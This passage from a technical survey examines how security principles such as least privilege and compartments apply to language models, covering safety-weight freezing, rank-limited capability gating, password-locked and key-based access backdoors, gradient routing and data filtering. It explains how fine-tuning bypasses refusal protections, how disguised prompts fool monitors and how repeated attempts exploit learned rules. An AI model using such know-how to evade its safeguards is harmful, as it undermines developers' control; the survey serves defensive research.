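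The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from a rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller number amplifies everything that remains. This part of the repair doesn't involve a backup component.

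Self-repair is evidence that a network can tolerate the loss of one component, but much weaker evidence that it can resist targeted damage, because an attacker who knows which layers compensate can damage those too. Repair also has limits. The nearly thirty layers that follow the super weight in Llama-7B don't make up for its loss.

Compensation also makes critical parts harder to find. The usual test of importance is to remove a component and see what happens, but a head that contributes a lot to the output may appear unimportant if later layers make up for its loss. A security team that ranked components by this test could overlook some that matter in normal operation.

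### Why protecting a necessary part may not be enough

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. Protecting that part is enough only if an attacker has no other way to stop it. The difference is easy to see in a model that refuses a request whenever the sum of two contributions is positive:

refusal score = A + B

Suppose a model refuses a request when the sum of two components, A and B, is positive. If A is 3 and B is −1, the score is 2 and the model refuses. An attacker who sets A to zero lowers the score to −1 and the model answers, so A is necessary for the refusal. But if the developer locks A at 3, the attacker can still lower the score to −1 by changing B from −1 to −4. Real models are far more complicated, but their later layers can likewise cancel what a protected part has written into the residual stream.

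Wei and colleagues tested this kind of protection by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions. Earlier work had shown that even harmless training can weaken refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
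| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped against very light fine-tuning, but made almost no difference with 50 examples or more, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The experiment doesn't show what those pathways are, and it covers only one model, but it is the most direct test here of whether protecting a part would be enough. Wei and colleagues propose making the weights behind refusal harder to separate from those behind general ability, so that an attacker can't remove refusal without losing general ability too.

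Super weights are similar. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention weights of OLMo-1B, leaving its super weights untouched, and accuracy on a science test rose from 60.7 to 66.9 percent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLP blocks, none of them super weights, gave 64.2 percent. Training only the super weights reduced accuracy to chance. So the weights a model needs most are not necessarily the ones that make its behaviour easiest to change.

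Guarding the super weights wouldn't prevent every collapse either. The bit that ruined Llama-2-7B in Liu and Chen's experiments is in an attention block, while the super weight that Yu and colleagues found in the same model is in an MLP block.

The same problem arises with facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps someone change it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, as follows:

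1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which it completes correctly with "Seattle".
2. They added noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which made the correct answer very unlikely.
3. They restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the correct answer became likely again, those layers carried information about the fact.

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Where the information was stored did little to predict where edits succeeded. At the sixth layer, where this editing method is normally applied, the correlation between how much of the information the layer carried and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the information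 about storage raised this only to 94.8 percent.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. Edits scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the location of a fact to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods. The high success rate is the important result for security, because an attacker who can't edit the layer where a fact is stored can edit another one. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested only short factual statements and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

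The password check in a mail server is worth protecting because the rest of the system makes it the only way to get to someone's mail. Nothing in an ordinary transformer forces a behaviour to pass through one set of weights, though developers can try to train the network to keep a function in one place.

Protecting weights also does nothing against an attacker who works only through inputs. Even if a developer locked every weight in a model, an adversarial suffix would work as well as before, because the locked parts would still be indirect entry points.

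## Least privilege, for what a network reveals and for what it can compute

Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack, unlike locking part of a network, which limits what the attacker can change. To apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, a designer needs a list of privileges to grant or withhold. An operating system has such a list because it records which process may read which file, but a transformer has no such record, and all 56 parts of Pythia-70M have the same privileges.

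Researchers have proposed several definitions of a privilege inside a neural network. It could be the ability to infer something about a person from the network's activations, the computation the network may carry out for a given request, or a permission the network has learned to follow.

### Privilege as the ability to infer an attribute

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers people who send their data to a company's machine learning service, and treats the company as the attacker. Someone might send a photograph to verify their identity, and the company might also use it to infer their race. To protect users, some systems run the early layers of the network on the user's device and send the company only the resulting activations, called a representation. Earlier researchers had hoped to train representations that contain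 only what the task needs. They called this least-privilege learning but never defined it precisely.

Stadler and colleagues define a privilege as the ability to learn the value of a particular attribute. Let X be the input, Z its representation, Y the label that the service is supposed to predict, and S any other attribute. They measure how much Z helps someone guess an attribute:

gain = log₂(accuracy with Z / accuracy of the best guess without Z)

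The gain measures how useful the representation is when the attribute is Y, and how much it leaks when the attribute is S. This measure of leakage assumes that the attacker guesses as well as the information allows.

Their first definition of least privilege sets a limit of γ bits on the leakage of every attribute other than the label:

Pr[guess S from Z] / Pr[guess S without Z] ≤ 2^γ

This is too strict. An attribute that matches "smiling" for every photograph except one rare one is technically different from the label, but any representation useful for detecting smiles will reveal it too.

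The company also has to learn the label to provide the service, and the label may reveal other things. In LFWA+, a set of labelled face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31. A service that predicts only attractiveness therefore learns something about gender. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. Their second definition allows it and limits only what Z adds:

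Pr[guess S from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S from Y] ≤ 2^γ, for every attribute S

A representation that meets this definition can still cause harm, since fundamental leakage may include something that the user wanted to keep private.

Stadler and colleagues prove that even this weaker definition conflicts with usefulness. If every label is possible for every input, a representation's gain on its task cannot exceed its leakage. Suppose half the photographs show people smiling, and a representation lets the service detect smiles with 90 percent accuracy. Its gain is log₂(0.9/0.5) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits, so its leakage is at least that much. This means that, for some attribute, the company's guesses are at least 1.8 times as accurate with the representation as with the label alone.

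A small example shows where this leakage comes from. Suppose two kinds of photograph, A and B, are equally common, and people label 90 percent of the A photographs as smiling but only 10 percent of the B photographs. If the representation reveals only the kind, someone can still guess the label with 90 percent accuracy.

Of the photographs labelled as smiling, nine tenths are A and one tenth are B. Suppose we divide these photographs into ten equal groups, with the A photographs split at random among nine of them and the B photographs forming the tenth. An attacker who knows only the label can guess a photograph's group correctly 10 percent of the time. An attacker who also has the representation is always right about B photographs and right one time in nine about A photographs, which gives 20 percent overall. The result is the same for the other photographs if we divide them in the same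 way with A and B swapped. The representation doubles the attacker's accuracy, a gain of 1 bit.

In this example, the representation is only a prediction of the label. It leaks because the prediction is sometimes wrong, and a company that knows both the prediction and the true label can tell which photographs are unusual. But nobody would mind if the company learned which of ten random groups a photograph belongs to. The theorem rules out a representation that reveals nothing beyond the label, but it doesn't show that the leaked attribute matters to people. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that a definition covering fewer attributes might allow a better trade-off.

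### When the theorem applies

A posterior is strictly positive when every label is possible for every input. This condition is reasonable for labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", because people disagree about them and make mistakes. It matters to the proof because learning the label then never rules out any input. Knowing the label therefore does not reduce the worst-case leakage, which is always at least as large as the gain on the task.

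The exception is a label that the input determines exactly, such as whether a number is even. The user's device can calculate the label and send nothing else. This achieves perfect least privilege, but only because the device has already done the computation the company was supposed to do. When every label is possible for every input, only representations unrelated to the input, such as a constant or random noise, achieve perfect least privilege. Stadler and colleagues leave the cases in between to future work.

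Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege learning would reduce accuracy less than differential privacy, which adds randomness so that an output reveals little about any one person. Local differential privacy limits how much more likely any representation can be for one input than for another. Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation with this protection meets their second definition with the same limit, and that the same bound on usefulness applies.

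They also tested whether ordinary attributes leak. They gave an attacker a fifth of the 13,143 labeled photographs in LFWA+ and used most of the rest to train networks that each predict one of 12 attributes. The attacker trained a classifier to infer other attributes from each network's last layer. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on its own task. Networks that detected smiling helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, and networks that detected oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

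Stadler and colleagues then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but the attacker's gain on some other attribute still exceeded the network's gain. They found similar leakage in earlier layers, in another type of network and in hospital records. On census data, with a different hiding method, the attacker's gain exceeded the network's for two of the four attributes tested.

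These comparisons show that useful networks leak information, but the leakage may be small. If 80 percent of people in a set of photographs are smiling, a network with 90 percent accuracy gains only 0.17 bits. An attacker can gain more than that by guessing another attribute modestly better.

The theorem also applies when one part of a network passes activations to another. A designer who wants a later layer to receive only the information it needs faces the same trade-off as the user of a face recognition service. But the theorem is about what activations reveal about an input. Developers of chat models often worry about the opposite case, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model's help with something harmful. Against such a user, privileges have to be defined in terms of what the network can do.

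### Privilege as computation

A language model service usually gives every user the same model with all its abilities. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes varying the model's abilities from one request to the next without changing the stored weights. It defines privilege as the internal computation the model can reach while processing a request.

The system has a monitor, an allocator and an enforcer. The monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text or facts about the user. The allocator turns these signals into a privilege setting, g, and the enforcer restricts the network to that setting. The aim is to keep the average g as low as possible while reaching a required accuracy.

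The enforcer works by replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, B and A. The columns of B and the rows of A come in a fixed order, and the enforcer keeps only the first g of each:

W(g) = B_g A_g

The number g limits the rank of the matrix, so its outputs lie in a space of at most g dimensions. The space for each value of g contains the spaces for all smaller values. For example, suppose a matrix of rank 2 turns the input (x, y) into (3x, y), and its first component alone produces (3x, 0). At g = 1, the second number of the output is always zero.

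Cutting an ordinary trained model down in this way ruins it, because its weights were trained to work together at full rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the two matrices. At each training step, they measure the model's prediction error at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then minimise a combination of the two:

total loss = e^(−a) × (loss at full rank) + a + e^(−b) × (loss at rank g) + b

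The numbers a and b are learned during training, with a separate one for each rank. They determine how much each loss counts, and adding them to the total stops training from reducing both weights to zero. After this fine-tuning, the model predicts general text almost as well at most lower ranks as at full rank.

The researchers tested small models on three kinds of true-or-false question: whether brackets balance, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given sequence. One of their allocators starts at the lowest rank and raises it step by step while the model's confidence in its answer is low. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose full rank is 896, and Pythia-1B, whose full rank is 2,048. The last two columns are averages over target accuracies of 80, 90 and 95 percent.

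| Model | Task | Accuracy at full rank | Accuracy at lowest rank | Accuracy with allocator | Average rank with allocator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Brackets | 99% | 92% | 94% | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Length | 99% | 71% | 90% | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Sequence | 100% | 78% | 90% | 178 |
| Pythia-1B | Brackets | 99% | 87% | 90% | 240 |
| Pythia-1B | Length | 99% | 96% | 96% | 128 |
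| Pythia-1B | Sequence | 100% | 76% | 89% | 291 |

Harder questions generally needed a higher rank, so the allocator could use a much lower rank for easy ones. This saves computation, but it is a strange way to assign privileges. If the same allocator handled requests for dangerous information, it would give harder requests a higher rank, regardless of who was asking.

### Suppressing chemistry and biology

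For safety, it would be more useful to restrict a model's ability in one subject without affecting the others. Rauba and colleagues replaced the matrices in the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B and reduced the rank of one matrix at a time. Most reductions had little effect on accuracy in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics, but a few mainly affected particular subjects.

They then searched for combinations of changes that would lower accuracy on chosen subjects. The search shortlisted 20 matrices and added one rank limit at a time, keeping the best eight combinations at each step. Each combination gained points for accuracy on the subjects to preserve and lost twice as many for accuracy on the subjects to suppress. It was also heavily penalized if accuracy on any preserved subject fell by more than one percentage point. Many different combinations worked. Some suppressed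 chemistry alone and others suppressed both chemistry and biology, with little damage to the remaining subjects.

A search like this can overfit by finding rank limits that happen to spoil answers to the particular test questions it uses. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) checked for this with the larger Qwen3-1.7B. It split each set of test questions in two, searched with one half and measured the result once on the other. The questions covered potentially dangerous knowledge in three fields.

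| Field | Accuracy above chance at full rank, new questions | Loss on questions used in the search | Loss on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 40.1 points | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Chemistry | 22.8 points | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6 points | 3.4 points | −1.0 points |

On new questions, the restricted model kept about nine tenths of its usable knowledge in biology and three quarters in chemistry. It did slightly better than before in cybersecurity. The method can therefore reduce a model's knowledge of some subjects selectively, but these restrictions are far too weak to keep dangerous knowledge from a user.

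It also matters whether a low rank removes an ability or only stops the model from showing it. Rauba and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B on the bracket task. They told the model to ignore the question and write a poem about the moon, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from the last layer's activations. At ranks of 512 and above, the probe usually found the answer even though the model didn't give it. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance, and the model could no longer solve the task even when asked normally.

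This is good evidence that a very low rank can remove a computation while the limit is in force. But the test covers one artificial task, and a more powerful probe might find information that a linear one misses. In experiments by Vanagas and colleagues, linear probes also suggested that the small amount of accuracy that disappeared was lost rather than hidden, but most of the knowledge could still be read from the last layer.

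### Whether a rank limit is a privilege

Rauba and colleagues describe a lower privilege setting as shrinking the model's "accessible function class". A function class is a set of functions, such as all those that a network of a given shape could compute with different weights. Limiting the rank does shrink this set, but a deployed model's weights are fixed, so each setting gives exactly one function, and a user who sends a prompt gets that function's output. Under their definition, a higher setting can reproduce any computation of a lower one if someone adjusts the additional components, but a user can't do this because the components are weights.

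So a lower setting is not necessarily safer. In the example above, the matrix produces (3x, y) at full rank and (3x, 0) at g = 1. If the first number helps the model answer a harmful request and the second helps it refuse, lowering the rank removes the refusal but not the ability to answer. Something similar could happen in a real model, since Wei and colleagues found ranks that were critical for refusal but not for general ability.

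The measurements also show that lower rank does not always mean less ability. When Vanagas and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the setting meant to suppress chemistry raised its score on new chemistry questions by about 4 points.

Rank also differs from an access right in that a rank of 300 specifies only an amount of computation, while an access right specifies an object, such as a payroll file, and an action, such as reading it. Rauba and colleagues do not assume a one-to-one match between a rank and an ability, and they call their measure of privilege a proxy. A single rank limit mainly affects difficult questions, but a dangerous question may be easy for the model and a harmless one may be hard. Separate limits for each matrix come closer to restricting a particular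 subject, though researchers have to find these limits by trial and error and measure what else they affect.

The system also depends on its monitor. Rauba and colleagues allow for signals about the user, but their experiments use only the prompt, which the attacker writes. If someone disguises a request for a dangerous recipe as chemistry homework and the monitor misclassifies it, the allocator will grant the rank that the answer needs, and the enforcer won't prevent the answer even if it works correctly.

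Vanagas and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each user a fixed profile, a set of rank limits tied to the user's identity. Ordinary software checks who the user is before the request reaches the model, so the wording of a prompt can't change the limits. This is an advantage over a refusal, which depends on how the model interprets the prompt. But the limits only help if they remove the ability they are meant to restrict.

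Rauba and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the limits achieve. They argue that an attacker can't recover a suppressed ability by repeated questioning unless the allocator grants more privilege. But they concede that suppressed abilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". The concession fits the evidence better, because a model with low rank in some matrices may still be able to compute the same answer in other ways. Someone with the weights can recover the abilities without fine-tuning, by setting every matrix back to full rank. Vanagas and colleagues therefore assume that users can only send requests.

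### Combining restrictions

Real access control has to combine rules. If one rule bars a user from biology and another bars them from chemistry, both should apply. Vanagas and colleagues combine two profiles by taking the lower rank limit for each matrix. They represent a group of users who share answers by the highest limit for each matrix, because the group can do at least as much as its most capable member in each subject.

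Restrictions mostly kept their effect when combined. In 35 of 180 comparisons on new questions, a combined profile suppressed a subject less than one of its parts did alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The damage to other abilities was less predictable. Each of the three profiles for Qwen3-1.7B raised perplexity by 9 to 12 percent on its own, while all three together raised it by 37 percent. In SmolLM2, no single profile changed accuracy on a group of unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but the three together reduced it by 17.1 points.

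This can happen even if the effects just add up. Suppose the right answer to a history question outscores the wrong ones by a margin of 1, and each of two profiles lowers that margin by 0.6. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together bring it to −0.2, and the model answers incorrectly. Vanagas and colleagues prove that no formula can put an upper bound on the combined damage based only on the damage each profile does alone. An administrator would therefore have to test every combination of restrictions, whereas two rules about files can be combined without affecting access to a third file.

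### Permissions learned in training

Developers can also train a model to answer certain questions only when the prompt contains a credential. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used this idea to study hidden abilities, training models to show a particular ability only when a password is present. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password, even when the examples came from a narrower field. The ability was still in the weights because the training had only taught the models when to use it.

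*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a form of access control. The key is a string of ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's own text. Training on pairs of responses taught the model to prefer a detailed answer when a restricted question came with the key, and a refusal when it didn't. This mechanism is a deliberate backdoor, a hidden trigger of the kind that attackers sometimes plant in a model.

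One test restricted medical questions, and another restricted facts about invented authors. A version of Llama-3 with 8 billion weights correctly answered or refused 99.8 percent of the time on the medical questions, where a model that ignored the key would have scored 60 percent. The same model scored 94.8 percent on the invented authors. This was only slightly better than the 90.9 percent that a model ignoring the key would have scored, because most of the test questions were unrestricted. The training did little harm to general ability, as accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9 percent.

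Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and none unlocked the restricted answers. But an attacker can instead try to talk the model out of its refusal, as with any other chat model, or get the key from someone who has it. The scheme has only one key and two levels of access. If the key leaks, the developer has to train the model to recognise a new one and ignore the old one, whereas a mail server's administrator can change a password.

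Other schemes allow more than two levels. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, subtly changes each query depending on who sent it, and trains the model to use these changes to recognise authorised users. *Chain-of-Authorization*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), puts permission labels in the prompt and trains the model to write out which permission the question requires, which permission the user has, and whether they match, before it answers or refuses.

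Li and colleagues tested this on three models with questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the user had permission for the wrong subject, the models answered at most 0.14 percent of the questions, or about one of the 732 in the test set. With an adapted version of SudoLM, they answered 79 to 100 percent, even without attempts to trick them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SudoLM, which Liu and colleagues designed for a single key, but it shows that a model can learn to respond to the presence of a credential without learning what the credential permits. The written check also resisted several known jailbreaks well.

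The results for users with no special permission were less consistent. Two of the models refused every question from them, but Qwen3-1.7B answered 6.5 percent. Accuracy for authorised users was also sometimes lower. On MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 57.0 percent with the written check, compared with 67.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues found evidence that the written check determines the answer. Before the model wrote the check, the last layer's activations looked much the same for authorised and unauthorised requests, and afterwards they formed separate clusters. When the researchers inserted a false statement into the check for an authorised user, the refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. This doesn't show whether a false statement could also make the model answer an unauthorised request, which is what an attacker would want.

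### Enforced rules and learned rules

The Dovecot mail server separates the code that reads a stranger's input from the password check and the mail. In a model with learned permissions, the same weights process the attacker's text, store the restricted knowledge and determine whether the model reveals it. Text that changes how the model interprets a request can therefore also change whether it reveals that knowledge.

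A company that fine-tunes models on private documents can enforce a stricter rule. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes letting a user access a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to see every document used to fine-tune it. The company doesn't need to predict how the model will behave, because even a model that recited all those documents would reveal nothing the user wasn't already allowed to read.

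The drawback is that people with different permissions may need different models. With ten departments, a user might be allowed to read documents from any of 1,023 combinations of departments. *AC-LoRA* reduces this burden by training a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each set of documents. When a user asks a question, the system picks relevant adapters from those the user has permission to use. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) also uses small sets of fine-tuned weights to control access. It proposes testing such systems by their "access advantage", which it measures in two ways. One uses attacks that try to detect which data a model was trained on, and the other compares how useful the model's answers are.

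Some methods combine an enforced rule with a learned one. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small module for each permission. The module alters the activations as the model writes its answer. They first compared the activations for the same question under different permissions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the differences, so the modules need to change only a small part of each vector. On questions about medical records, the answers revealed information beyond the user's permission in 0 to 2.5 percent of cases. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also controls access through activations, but without training.

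With these methods, ordinary software can guarantee that the right module runs for each user, but not that the module works. The restricted records are also still in the text that the model reads. The table shows what software can enforce in each scheme and what depends on training.

| Scheme | What software can enforce | What depends on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models for groups of readers | Which documents train a model and who may use it | How good the answers are |
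| Separate adapters for sets of documents | Which adapters run for a user | How good the answers are |
| Rank limits | The rank of each matrix | Whether the restricted ability disappears |
| Permission modules | Which module changes the activations | Whether restricted information stays out of the answer |
| Written permission check | Which labels appear in the prompt | Whether the model compares them correctly and obeys the result |
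| Secret key | Who receives the key | Whether the model refuses without it |

An enforced rule can fail too, for example if the software has a bug or an administrator gives someone the wrong permission. But engineers can inspect the code and correct the mistake. A learned rule has a failure rate, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly. Rauba and colleagues give the usual formula for the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p:

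chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model wrongly answers one attempt in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

Enforced rules work best when the restricted information is in separate documents or adapters. They are much harder to apply to what a model learned in its original training, because the same weights store knowledge of chemistry, history and everything else. The rule for companies' documents avoids this difficulty by starting from a publicly available model and restricting only what fine-tuning adds, so it cannot withhold dangerous chemistry already in the public model.

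## Building compartments and trust boundaries into a network

Developers can give restricted knowledge weights of its own from the start, by changing the training so that certain data alters only certain weights.

Whether this creates a compartment depends on what passes across its boundary. Removing a compartment from a network should remove one ability and leave the others intact, and the remaining weights should no longer contain the removed ability.

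### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, a network makes a prediction, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error. It calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Any example can therefore change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which examples change which weights:

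1. The developer reserves part of the network, such as a group of neurons in several MLP blocks, and labels some of the training data as belonging there.
2. Every example passes through the whole network, so the reserved neurons contribute to every prediction.
3. For a labelled example, the developer multiplies the gradients by a mask, typically 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the other neurons in the same layers. Within those layers, only the reserved neurons learn from the example. Unlabelled examples train the network as usual.
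4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons.

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and images of 5 to 9 to train only the other 16, and added a penalty for using more numbers than necessary.

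To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The results hardly varied over 20 runs. Such a split doesn't happen by itself, since an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can also rebuild the other group well.

### Why related knowledge gathers in one place

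Developers rarely have complete labels, so it matters where the network stores what it learns from unlabelled examples. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this effect absorption and explain that the reserved part becomes useful for related examples too, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

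Suppose the correct output for a question about viruses is 1, and the network outputs r + s, where r is a reserved weight, s is a shared weight, and both start at 0. If every example trains both weights equally, each ends at 0.5, so deleting r leaves half the output.

Now suppose half the examples have labels and train only r. It learns twice as fast as s, so the error disappears when r is 2/3 and s is 1/3, and deleting r leaves a third of the output. A developer who threw away the labelled examples and trained on the rest would do worse, because the unlabelled examples would eventually teach the network the full output of 1 and no separate part could be deleted to reduce it.

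Cloud and colleagues found the same advantage in a small language model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at predicting stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. When every such story was labelled, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining if the model had been trained from scratch without those stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data they routed.

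They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text, then tried to bring virology back by fine-tuning on two biology documents. The table shows the prediction error, where lower values mean better predictions.

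| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology papers | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion itself did at least as much damage to general text as to biology, so the reserved neurons had not become a compartment for virology. After recovery, the error was still 0.18 higher than before on biology papers, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The increase on biology papers was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the damage was not limited to those words. However, the model was retrained on only two documents, which is very little.

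### Selective gradient masking

Performance on general text suffered partly because the rest of the network had never been trained to work without the reserved neurons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) added this training. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of data differently.

| Training data | Prediction | Weights that learn |
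| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as unwanted | Uses the whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | All |

They also masked the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which still allowed unwanted data to change some of the shared weights. Masking the weight gradients prevents this for labelled data.

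To measure what still leaked through unlabelled data, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one test, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7 percent. With filtering, the leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish text the filter misses.

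Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

### Fine-tuning as a common test

Besides gradient routing, developers have two other ways to produce a model without a particular ability. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns it, or use unlearning to remove it from a finished model. Researchers can compare the three methods by measuring how easily fine-tuning restores the ability and how much worse the model gets at other tasks.

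Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, aiming to remove the models' knowledge of biology. For unlearning, they used RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its activations on the unwanted subject. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the data.

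| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion tokens in the full training data, or 3.7 percent. Relearning after masking or strict filtering therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained. After unlearning, it took less than a tenth, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, as in Che and colleagues' experiments.

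Strict filtering kept the model from learning medicine and chemistry. The masked model learned some of both, yet was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. Masking also slowed learning on general subjects by about 5 percent. This may explain part of the masked model's resistance to fine-tuning, because its advantage over a similarly weak filtered model disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

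Filtering also works in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, about 8 percent of the main training documents. A milder version, applied in the last phase of training, used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. All the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

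The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. In their tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting, the method that had resisted input attacks well in Che and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't bring back any biology in the filtered models.

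However, the filtered models could answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but the model can still read and reason about facts that an attacker supplies. Filtering is therefore much weaker against an attacker who can look up the knowledge than against one who has the weights but lacks the knowledge.

### Several removable parts

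Filtering produces one model per training run, so a company that wants to give different users different abilities has to train several. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that avoids this by adding small modules to each MLP block, one for each restricted subject. Virology text always trains the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared weights. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 combinations of abilities.

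Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with earlier stages of an ordinary model's training. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. Much of that score reflects general skill with language, so even a model trained without any virology text scores well above zero.

With complete labels, GRAM models with a module removed performed much like filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method, but much less of the effect of filtering or GRAM. When only half the data had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to forget, while filtering scored 0.85.

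Turning on all four modules together didn't reduce performance on the subjects they were supposed to support, whereas separately trained adapters interfered with each other. The rank limits of Vanagas and colleagues had also done unpredictable damage when combined. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant.

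As with rank limits, anyone with the complete weights file can switch a module back on. To protect a downloadable model, the developer has to delete the module before release.

The modules also aren't isolated while they run, because they read from and write to the same residual stream as the rest of the network. An attacker who gets past a refusal can use every module that is switched on. Gradient routing and its successors let developers remove a module with little damage to the rest of the network, but they don't contain an attack on a module that is in use.

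### Why a transformer mixes instructions and data

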